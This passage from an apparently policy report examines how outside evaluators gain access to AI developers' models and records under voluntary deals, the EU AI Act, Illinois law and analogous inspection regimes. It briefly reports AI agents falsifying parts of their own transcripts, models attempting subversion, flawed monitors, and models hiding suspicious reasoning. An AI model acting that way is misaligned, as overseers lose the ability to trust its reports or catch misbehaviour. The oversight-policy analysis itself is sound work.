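OpenAI promised Apollo access to its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, which would help if the flags cover internal use. The flags alone would still be weak evidence for the claim, because METR and Redwood found flaws in the monitors. Apollo would also need a sample of the logs that the monitors did not flag.

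Taken literally, the claim that "models have not attempted subversion during internal use" covers every model OpenAI has ever used. Agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of their own transcripts, so if a security test counts as internal use, the claim was false before Apollo started. Apollo will presumably assess the claim only for agreed models and periods. Readers will need to know which ones, because OpenAI could make the claim true by choosing a period in which no model attempted subversion.

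For one model, a single run could give Apollo much of what it needs to assess the claim that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion. The run includes the chain of thought, which Apollo could compare with what the model did. The records of training interventions would show whether staff had trained the model to stop writing suspicious thoughts. But Apollo also needs examples of subversion to test whether the monitors catch them, and the cases already flagged won't include the ones that are hardest to detect. Apollo could create examples by instructing a checkpoint to subvert its task, although a model following such an instruction may reason more openly than one acting on its own.

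For one model, the run could answer much of Apollo's question about training and some of its questions about testing and detection, but very little about internal use. OpenAI's own approach to alignment also suggests that the run alone would be limited evidence. The company combines fixed tests, observation of models in training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour, and it considers the combination stronger evidence than any one of them. If the run is all that Apollo gets, Nightingale's prediction will probably come true for at least the claim about internal use.

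### What Anthropic's evaluators have been able to publish

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, because it can't publish everything that bears on its safety decisions. Evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Besides METR, SecureBio and Accenture, Anthropic has held early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

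The terms Anthropic announced are broader than those OpenAI gave Apollo on almost every point. The table's information about Anthropic comes from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims, for agreed models and periods |
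| Tools and records | Broadly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Relevant materials that OpenAI provides |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI approves |
| Approval before publication | None | None mentioned, but OpenAI must attest to what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions |
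| What readers may learn about redactions | Their nature, and whether METR thinks them justified | How they affect the conclusions |

Anthropic doesn't offer these terms to everyone. It has three tiers of evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News. This requirement is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's policy of deciding for itself what to publish, and it resembles the approval clause in OpenAI's 2025 contracts.

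METR has published three pieces of work on Anthropic since the announcement, though at least one came from an earlier arrangement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and their conclusions didn't change while the company reviewed the draft. They expected different terms in future.

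The other two pieces appeared on 5 November and were based on much deeper access. In an 11-week investigation, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR drew partly on employee interviews and informal Slack polls. METR also had data on unreleased models, without which the acceleration is much harder to see.

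METR disagreed with Anthropic after Anthropic gave it access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this, which is better evidence of editorial freedom than a favourable report would have been.

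According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

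These redactions went well beyond customer data and model architecture. METR says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than Anthropic had described three weeks earlier. The most likely reason is that the investigation ran on older terms. If its 11 weeks ended around publication, it began in August, before Amodei made his pledge. METR's next report should show whether Anthropic keeps to the narrower list. OpenAI's evaluators had been under contract for less than three weeks when Meinke complained, so it is too early to compare what the two programmes have found.

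Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit, since details of how to speed up AI research could worsen the problem METR was studying. But the loss is serious because, according to METR, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure about it. Other experts could have helped interpret it. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had made a related argument in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for evaluators to verify safety claims as an auditor verifies accounts, and that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on private judgement.

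METR reported, for example, that it saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Someone who suspects that a chip shortage will slow progress can read METR's conclusion but can't see how METR dealt with that possibility.

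## What does the law let a developer refuse or postpone?

No statute gave Apollo a right to OpenAI's records, so the December dispute was about what OpenAI had promised. A developer with a legal duty to give access may object to a request, ask for more time or set security rules only as far as the law allows.

The European Union has the strongest law on outside audits. In the United States, Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the White House relies on a voluntary agreement.

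### How the EU can demand access to a model

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises their developers and has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It normally starts by requesting documents under Article 91. If the documents don't provide enough information, it can examine the model itself.

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows an evaluation on two grounds. The AI Office may check whether a developer complies with the Act if the documents the Office already has are insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do the evaluation itself, or the Commission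 can appoint independent experts.

The request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the developer's deadline for providing access, and the fines for missing it. Article 92 doesn't set the deadline, so the Commission could allow a week for an interface that already exists and a month for source code that the developer has to move to a secure room.

Article 92 mentions access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains that this can include the weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while using it. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. These rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the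 Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The rules also cover cases where a developer grants access that is too slow or restricted to use. If an evaluator needs 15,000 runs and the developer caps it at 100 a day, the tests would take 150 days. The Commission can prevent this by setting a minimum speed and capacity in its decision, and the developer must remove any technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that staff can't watch which tests the evaluators run.

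A developer might argue in court that these rules go further than Article 92, which doesn't mention weights or employee-level access. The argument has some merit, because an implementing regulation can't create powers that the underlying law lacks. But the Article's phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad, and an evaluator looking for hidden behaviour may need more than an interface. In its April comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the broad access powers and called the provisions it endorsed "meaningful clarifications".

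Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, so a developer could argue that the Commission has no power to evaluate a model it keeps for its own use and never intends to release.

### Which objections the EU rules allow

A developer that receives a request under Article 92 has several possible objections, and they differ greatly in legal force.

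| Objection | Its position under the EU rules |
|---|---|
| The AI Office already has enough documents | Relevant if the evaluation is about compliance, but not if it is about systemic risk |
| The AI Office held no dialogue with the developer first | No ground for refusal, because Article 92 makes the dialogue optional for the Office |
| The request is broader than the evaluation needs | A lawful objection, since the access must suit the evaluation's objectives |
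| An expert is not independent | A lawful objection if the developer gives reasons, but the Commission decides |
| The developer needs more time | A lawful request if the developer makes it before the deadline and gives reasons |
| The material is a trade secret | A reason for protective measures, but not by itself for withholding what the evaluation needs |

A developer can ask for more time, but it must ask before the deadline passes. Suppose the Commission requires access to a model's weights by 1 June, and the developer's secure room won't be ready until 15 June. The developer can write on 20 May, explain the problem and offer access through an interface in the meantime. The Commission then considers whether the developer has supported its request well enough and whether the extra two weeks would harm the investigation. The deadline still applies while the Commission considers the request,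 so the developer should keep preparing.

When choosing an expert, the Commission has to consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate the AI Office's choice, because METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but a developer could hire most of the experienced evaluators and later cite those contracts as evidence that the evaluators lack independence.

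The rules make it difficult for a developer to delay an audit by objecting to the expert. A developer may submit reasoned observations about an expert, but the Commission can end the appointment on that basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the Act's criteria. The developer has no veto, and no clause lets it withhold access while its objection is pending. If the objection is correct but hard to prove, the developer may have to give access to someone it reasonably distrusts. The expert must still keep the developer's secrets, and the Commission must assess the expert's information security before appointing them.

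Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only what they strictly need. A developer can therefore object that an evaluation of cyber-attack skills doesn't require its plans for next year's product, but it can't withhold the safeguards being tested on the grounds that they would be valuable to a competitor.

If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can require the developer to justify its confidentiality claims document by document, and to supply a version with the secrets removed and a short description of each removal. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential, so a developer that marks everything confidential risks losing protection for the pages that deserve it.

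A developer can ask the EU's courts to annul a decision demanding access. Under the EU treaties, bringing a case doesn't suspend the decision, although the court can order a suspension. A developer is within its rights to sue while giving access, but if it keeps the evaluators out without a suspension, it takes the risk that it will lose the case.

### What refusal costs in the EU

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Failing to give access for an evaluation is a separate ground for a fine under Article 101, so the Commission doesn't have to prove the model was dangerous.

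Before imposing the fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages. This period doesn't extend the deadline for access. The developer can also see the documents behind the findings, and outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read unredacted versions on its behalf. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

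A developer is unlikely to avoid a fine by stalling until the Commission's time limit runs out. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from when it ends. Each request for documents or access restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, and the period pauses while a court considers the case.

A fine imposed years later does little for an audit that was supposed to inform a release. The Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. To do this, it must find on first examination that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage. Refusing access might count as the breach, but the Commission would still need evidence of the urgent risk, which is difficult to get without access.

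### The first use of these powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set asked about safety and security, including independent external evaluations, and the other asked about copyright and summaries of training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, which the Commission did not name. The Mondaq article gives that number only for the copyright requests.

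According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system under the Office's supervision, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. But requests to developers of general-purpose models fall under Article 91, and failure to comply with one is a ground for a fine under Article 101. These developers would therefore be unwise to treat the word "simple" as permission not to answer.

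On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall them. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If these environments work, developers will have a weaker case for postponing a test on the grounds that the evaluator's computers are insecure.

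Nobody appears to have reported an Article 92 evaluation yet. The EU's cyber-security agency, which was relying on a promise from Anthropic, spent months negotiating over Mythos 5. The AI Office wouldn't need the developer's agreement in the same way, but until it issues a demand, nobody knows how short its deadlines will be or how readily it will extend them.

### What the EU's code of practice expects

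An evaluation under Article 92 happens only if the AI Office asks for one. For routine testing before a release, the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more relevant. Under its Safety and Security chapter, signatories should have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests, with two exceptions.

The first is for a model that is at least as safe, with regard to the risk in question, as one that has already been properly assessed. This makes sense for a minor update, since repeating every external test after a small change would waste evaluators' time. But the developer makes the comparison, and the developer could be wrong about exactly what an external test would have checked. A new model might match the old one's scores on standard benchmarks and still be better at hiding its misbehaviour.

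The second exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. To use it, the developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must have contacted suitable candidates promptly. Qualified evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models, and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect any confidential information they need. A developer may therefore turn away an evaluator with poor security and still comply with the code, but it should keep looking for another.

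A developer has to start looking for evaluators well before release. If it plans to release a model on 1 June, and allows 20 business days for its call for evaluators and 20 for the tests, it has to publish the call by about 6 April, eight weeks earlier. This schedule leaves no time for holidays, vetting or a contract. A developer that publishes its call on 11 May has no good claim that evaluators were unavailable, because it left too little time for anyone to do the work.

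A developer that genuinely can't find anyone to run external tests must still take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The code doesn't specify how much weight to give that uncertainty, so a developer could acknowledge it in one sentence and release the model anyway.

A developer that hasn't signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can try to comply with the AI Act in other ways. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test their models, including by attacking them, but doesn't expressly require outside testers. A non-signatory could argue that its internal tests are good enough, but it would have to persuade the AI Office, which asked about external evaluations in its first questions about safety.

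### Illinois: a right to materials

Unlike Article 92, Illinois law requires regular audits whether or not a regulator suspects a problem. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this duty to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after first meeting these criteria if that is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

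The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the relevant section of the law. Among other things, the developer must publish and follow a framework, which it writes itself, for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon. Because the audit checks compliance, the auditor could find that a developer followed its framework perfectly even though the framework was too weak to detect a dangerous model.

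The auditor must get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the law. The developer may set security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and sign a confidentiality agreement, and it may forbid copying and note-taking.

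A developer may set conditions on how the auditor sees materials, but the law has no clause that lets the developer withhold necessary material for being secret. If the framework says that outsiders will test each new model for biological risks, the auditor will probably need their full reports. The developer could lawfully require the auditor to read those reports in a locked room, but refusing to show them would break the law.

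A ban on taking notes could damage the audit, because an auditor can't reliably compare 500 pages of test results with a framework from memory. The developer could reasonably keep the notes on its premises, or have its security staff check them for secrets before the auditor takes them away. If the developer forbids notes altogether, the auditor can argue that it has lost the access the law guarantees, but the law expressly lists restrictions on note-taking among the permitted rules.

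Several other questions have no answer in the text:

- It doesn't define "materials". Documents and logs surely qualify, but the auditor may not be entitled to run the model or interview staff. The report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, which would be hard without interviews.
- It names nobody to decide what is reasonably necessary. A developer may honestly think that an auditor checking its framework doesn't need the training data, and the auditor may disagree.
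- It gives the developer no deadline for producing materials and sets no date by which the audit must end. The developer has to publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, so a company that hands over documents slowly also postpones publication.
- It doesn't tie the audit to a release. A developer could launch a model in February and show its records to that year's auditor in November.

It is also unclear whether a developer can be penalized for refusing to give an auditor materials. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Punishable violations include failing to have a third party perform the audit "as required", but the list doesn't specifically mention refusing materials. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the required access doesn't meet the law's requirements, and the developer could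 reply that it hired an auditor and got a report. The attorney general's argument seems stronger, since otherwise the right to materials would mean very little.

The auditor has some ways to make a refusal public. Its report must describe material deviations from the law's requirements, including the requirement to give the auditor access, and must state what kind of information the auditor reviewed. An auditor who didn't get the test results should therefore say so.

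The developer may then redact the report before publishing it where necessary to protect trade secrets, cyber-security, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must keep the original, and describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. Avoiding embarrassment isn't a permitted reason, so a developer can't lawfully redact a sentence only because it records a refusal. But the attorney general would find it hard to notice an unjustified redaction, because the state also receives the redacted version, even when it requests the report. The law does exempt full copies held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, which implies that officials may sometimes have them.

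The whistleblower rules protect employees who work on serious safety incidents when they report certain dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or the right people within the company. The rules don't list outside auditors, so an employee who tells an auditor about a suppressed test result may have less protection than one who tells the attorney general.

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.005% of that revenue. A fine that small would hardly deter a company that wanted to hide something valuable, though a lawsuit by the attorney general might frighten customers and investors.

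The law can also make a voluntary promise binding. A developer can be penalised for failing to follow its own framework, so if the framework promises outside evaluators 20 business days with each model, giving them five is a violation. The drawback is that a cautious lawyer will advise the company not to specify the number of days.

### New York and California

Illinois was the third state to pass a comprehensive frontier AI safety law, and its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement is one of its main additions. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the California and New York laws require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them, while Illinois adds independent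 verification. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent audit duty in the other two states' laws.

Under SB 53, a large developer must report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it can lawfully report that none were. It would break the law if it claimed an external assessment that never happened, or if it turned evaluators away after promising in its published framework to use them. The RAISE Act doesn't require outside audits either, so a New York developer that refuses one is normally acting lawfully. Redaction rules in such laws cover what the public can read and give evaluators no right to see the unredacted text.

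Latham & Watkins published its comparison in July, before California passed more legislation in September, so it may be out of date for that state. Two California bills deal with auditors more directly. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers that applied, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. An early version of AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct.

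Both drafts would have regulated auditors. A register can help a developer find a competent auditor and help the public complain about a bad one, but it doesn't give the auditor a right of access to the developer's systems. Under the SB 813 draft, a developer that refused a certifier's request would have risked losing its certificate, but a developer that never applied for one would not have faced that risk. Later amendments to these bills would have to add any right to demand access.

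### What the White House Accord leaves open

At the federal level, developers have mostly made promises. The June 2026 executive order calls for them to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is also voluntary.

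The Accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models and have both an internal team and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the commitments word for word.

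The text doesn't specify which models or records the auditor may see, how long the audit should last, or whether the auditor may speak to staff. It doesn't define "independent" or require anyone to publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will develop standards among themselves. A company could comply with the wording by showing an auditor of its choice a small sample of its monitoring records.

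According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), the companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to announce by that day how they will put their internal controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

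These dates make it easier to tell whether a company is late. If it has no auditor on 1 January, it has missed a date it agreed to. But the companies set no date for giving the auditor access or for receiving its first report. A company that signs a contract on 31 December has met the date even if the auditor sees nothing until March. The committee could then meet on 31 January and have to rely mainly on what the company's own staff told it.

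A refusal under the Accord has no legal penalty. The auditor can complain to the board committee, which is better than complaining to the manager who refused, but the committee's members also have a duty to the company. The auditor can also resign, though its contract may forbid it from explaining why.

A company's statements about an audit can have legal consequences even if the audit is voluntary. From 1 January 2027, Illinois prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that shows its auditor a tenth of the monitoring records may comply with the Accord, but it may break Illinois law if it then announces that the auditor has confirmed its monitoring works throughout the company.

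The Accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's and has comparable rules on reporting incidents. The Accord is a page of voluntary commitments and meets neither condition. But its signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and a federal law that did so could displace the state's requirement if it also specified what the auditor is entitled to see.

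## How do other inspection regimes tell a reasonable delay from obstruction?

The EU lets an AI developer ask for more time if it gives reasons, but no public decision yet shows which reasons the Commission will accept. Other inspection regimes have had longer to work this out. American drug inspectors judge whether a company has a reasonable explanation for a delay. Chemical weapons inspectors follow a timetable that limits how long any dispute can last. Financial auditors warn readers about missing evidence, whoever is to blame. EU law gives large online platforms only two grounds for objecting to a researcher's request for data.

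Writers on AI audits often draw on other industries. Raji and colleagues, for example, used 13 audit schemes from other industries to argue that secrecy is no reason to shut auditors out. The comparison is harder to apply to delay, because each of these regimes relies on something that AI audits often lack.

### Drug inspections: is there a reasonable explanation?

Since 2012, US law has treated a drug as adulterated if the factory's owner or operator delays, denies or limits an inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or refuses to let inspectors in. The company then can't lawfully sell the drug, even if nothing is wrong with it, and the FDA doesn't have to prove that a delay hid anything. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

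Treating every delay as obstruction would be very harsh. In *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024), which replaced guidance from 2014, the FDA promises to consider reasonable explanations. The guidance isn't legally binding, but its examples show how the agency thinks.

| Stage | Conduct that may make the product adulterated | Explanation the FDA may accept |
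|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a date | The company asks for a later date without a good reason, or doesn't reply | The factory makes the drug once a month and wants inspectors to see production running |
| Entering the factory | Staff leave the inspector in a conference room, without documents or anyone to talk to, for so long that it disrupts the inspection | The inspector must first put on protective clothing or complete safety training |
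| Watching production | The company stops production for the whole inspection without a good reason | The factory is closed for scheduled maintenance when inspectors arrive unannounced |
| Taking photographs | Staff resist photographs that the inspector needs | Photography would damage the product |
| Producing records | The company misses the deadline without a good reason | The records are very numerous, need translation, are in storage elsewhere, or are in use on the production line |

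The FDA sets a deadline for each request instead of applying a fixed number of days. A company with a good reason for missing the deadline should agree on a new one with the agency. A large volume of records can therefore excuse a delay, but not an indefinite one.

During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI gave a similar reason for not assembling the broader records METR had requested. The FDA might well accept that explanation, but it would expect an agreed delivery date. OpenAI supplied more than a thousand transcripts about two weeks later, so it could probably have promised at least part of the material by a set date.

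The FDA may also consider a company to be limiting an inspection if it deletes columns from a spreadsheet before sharing it, or locks the file so that inspectors can't search or sort it. An AI developer could limit an audit in the same way by giving an evaluator thousands of transcripts as printed pages, or by removing the timestamps that show which agent acted first.

The statute lets drug companies withhold financial and pricing data, most sales and personnel data, and some research data from FDA inspectors. Companies can redact this information, but not anything inspectors are entitled to see, even if it is a trade secret. Other laws protect trade secrets from public disclosure once the FDA has them. An AI developer could likewise agree with an evaluator beforehand that salaries and customer prices are off limits. That would leave less room for dispute than a general exception for intellectual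 property.

The penalty is harder to transfer to AI because a private evaluator can't make a model unlawful to sell. A legislature could give a regulator that power, and the EU can already fine a developer for refusing access. But banning a model that hospitals rely on could hurt patients. The FDA faces the same problem with a drug in short supply. A regulator would need some discretion about when to ban a model, but a developer might then conclude that its most important products are safe from the penalty.

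Delay is also a bigger problem for AI audits. A drug inspector who waits a month for the next production run will probably see the same process making the same drug, but in that time an AI developer may have replaced the model that an evaluator was waiting to test.

Someone also has to decide whether an explanation for a delay is reasonable. The FDA makes that judgement about its own inspections, and a company that disagrees can go to court. In a voluntary AI audit, the evaluator wants access and the developer wants to control it, so neither is well placed to judge the dispute.

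### Chemical weapons: negotiation against a clock

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request a challenge inspection. The treaty's executive council can stop a frivolous or abusive request within 12 hours, by a three-quarters majority. Otherwise the inspected state has to let the inspectors in, but it can negotiate over what they see.

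Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex limits how long each stage of a challenge inspection may take. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces the text in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. In the table, "perimeter" means the boundary of the area that inspectors will examine.

| Latest time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country | The inspected state learns which site they want to see |
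| 12 hours after they arrive | The state starts recording all vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after they arrive | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours after they arrive | The state has brought them to the site |
| 72 hours after they reach the site | If the two sides still disagree, the state's proposed perimeter becomes final |
| 108 hours after they arrive in the country | The inspectors have access inside the perimeter originally requested |

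A state that uses all the time allowed for argument can keep inspectors out for four and a half days after they arrive. It gains little else, because any perimeter it proposes must include all of the requested one. The timetable is shorter for most sites already declared under the treaty. The state must bring inspectors to the site within 24 hours, and the briefing and discussion of the inspection plan may take no more than three hours.

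The inspection may last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees. The treaty counts these hours from when inspectors get access to the site, so earlier arguments don't shorten the inspection. AI evaluators have no such protection when they get access late but the release date stays the same.

While they wait, inspectors may watch the exits, search departing vehicles within agreed limits, and take samples of air, soil and waste water around the perimeter. They can't search people or private cars, so somebody might still smuggle out a small item.

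#### What a state may hide, and what it must do instead

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access let a state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers from offices, cover equipment with shrouds, and log off computers. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists, so that inspectors learn nothing else from the samples about what the factory makes.

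A state that gives less than full access has to make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It must not use secrecy to conceal a violation.

A state can also limit the number of buildings inspectors enter but let them choose which ones, and this can work well. Suppose a site has 50 buildings, five of which contain evidence of a violation, and the inspectors may enter ten. If they choose at random, they have about a 69% chance of entering at least one of the five, whereas a state that chose the ten itself could make sure the inspectors found nothing.

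An AI developer could use the same method by limiting the number of transcripts evaluators read but letting the evaluators draw them at random. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI at first chose the transcripts itself.

Developers could adapt some of the other measures too:

- Instead of recording vehicles, a developer could preserve its logs from the moment it receives a request.
- Instead of restricting chemical analysis, it could search secret training data for the evaluator and report only whether it found a match. The evaluator would need some way to check the search, for example by planting a few records that it ought to find.
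- Instead of lifting part of a shroud, it could show the evaluator a disputed document on a company computer without letting a copy leave the building.

The chemical weapons treaty's reporting rules are also useful for AI. Inspectors must assess in their report how much access and cooperation they received and whether it was enough to do their job, whereas Apollo had to negotiate with OpenAI for the right to disclose such limits. The inspected state receives a draft within 20 days of the inspection and can identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The treaty's Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors, adopts the state's proposed changes where possible but makes the final decision.

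#### Where the comparison breaks down

A finding of "no match" is less informative in an AI audit than in a chemical inspection. The treaty lists the chemicals that matter, and laboratories know how to detect them. AI evaluators have no treaty list of the forms of deception a model must not show, and two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a transcript shows deception.

The timetable is also largely untested. By 2021, the convention had been in force for more than two decades, but no state had requested a challenge inspection. Governments agreed to strict deadlines, but it is unclear whether they would meet them in a real dispute. They may have hesitated to request inspections because accusing another country is politically risky. An AI treaty could have the same problem, and inspection rights may not deter violations if governments are afraid to use them.

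According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the International Atomic Energy Agency must give a state at least 24 hours' notice before it inspects an undeclared location of the agency's choice. For certain inspections of declared nuclear facilities, it needs to give only two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

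The chemical treaty's 12-hour limit covers only the time until inspectors reach the country, and access can take another 108 hours, so it is misleading to call it stricter than a 24-hour limit. A developer that advertises "access within a day" could mislead people in the same way if evaluators get a login on Monday but don't get the records they need until Friday.

A short notice period like the two-hour one might also suit evaluators who already work inside a company. They have passed the security checks and have accounts, so the developer should need much less time to show them another log than to admit a new team. Short notice alone won't protect digital evidence, though, since somebody can delete a file in seconds. The duty to preserve records would have to begin no later than the request, even if access came later.

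### Financial audits: what could the missing evidence change?

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are reliable. When the auditor can't get enough evidence, the opinion has to change, and how much it changes depends on whether the missing evidence is *material* and whether it is *pervasive*. It is material if it could conceal an error large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. It is pervasive if the possible errors affect many parts of the accounts or make up a large share of them.

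The table adapts two examples from *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, as published by South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, and adds a rough AI equivalent. In the audit examples, a company has net assets of €100 million, and its auditor treats errors above €1 million as material. In the AI equivalent, an evaluator wants to know whether a developer's agents misbehaved while employees were using them.

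| What the financial auditor can't check | Possible errors | Opinion | What the AI evaluator can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200,000 of stock | Not material | Clean | One afternoon's logs from a minor tool |
| An €8 million stake in a foreign company | Material but not pervasive | Qualified | All logs from one department |
| A joint venture worth €92 million | Material and pervasive | Disclaimed, if the auditor doesn't withdraw | Logs from almost every department |

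In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the missing evidence. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion. IRBA rules out softer phrases such as "subject to" because they aren't clear or forceful enough. An auditor who disclaims an opinion must also write that it "was engaged to audit" the accounts, not that it audited them. It can't include a clean opinion on one part of those accounts in the same report, since the company might quote that part on its own.

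An AI evaluator could adopt these rules now. If it saw too little to reach a conclusion, it could forbid the developer to announce that the evaluator had "audited" the model. The developer could still say that the evaluator did useful work, as long as it described that work accurately.

#### Asking first, then looking elsewhere

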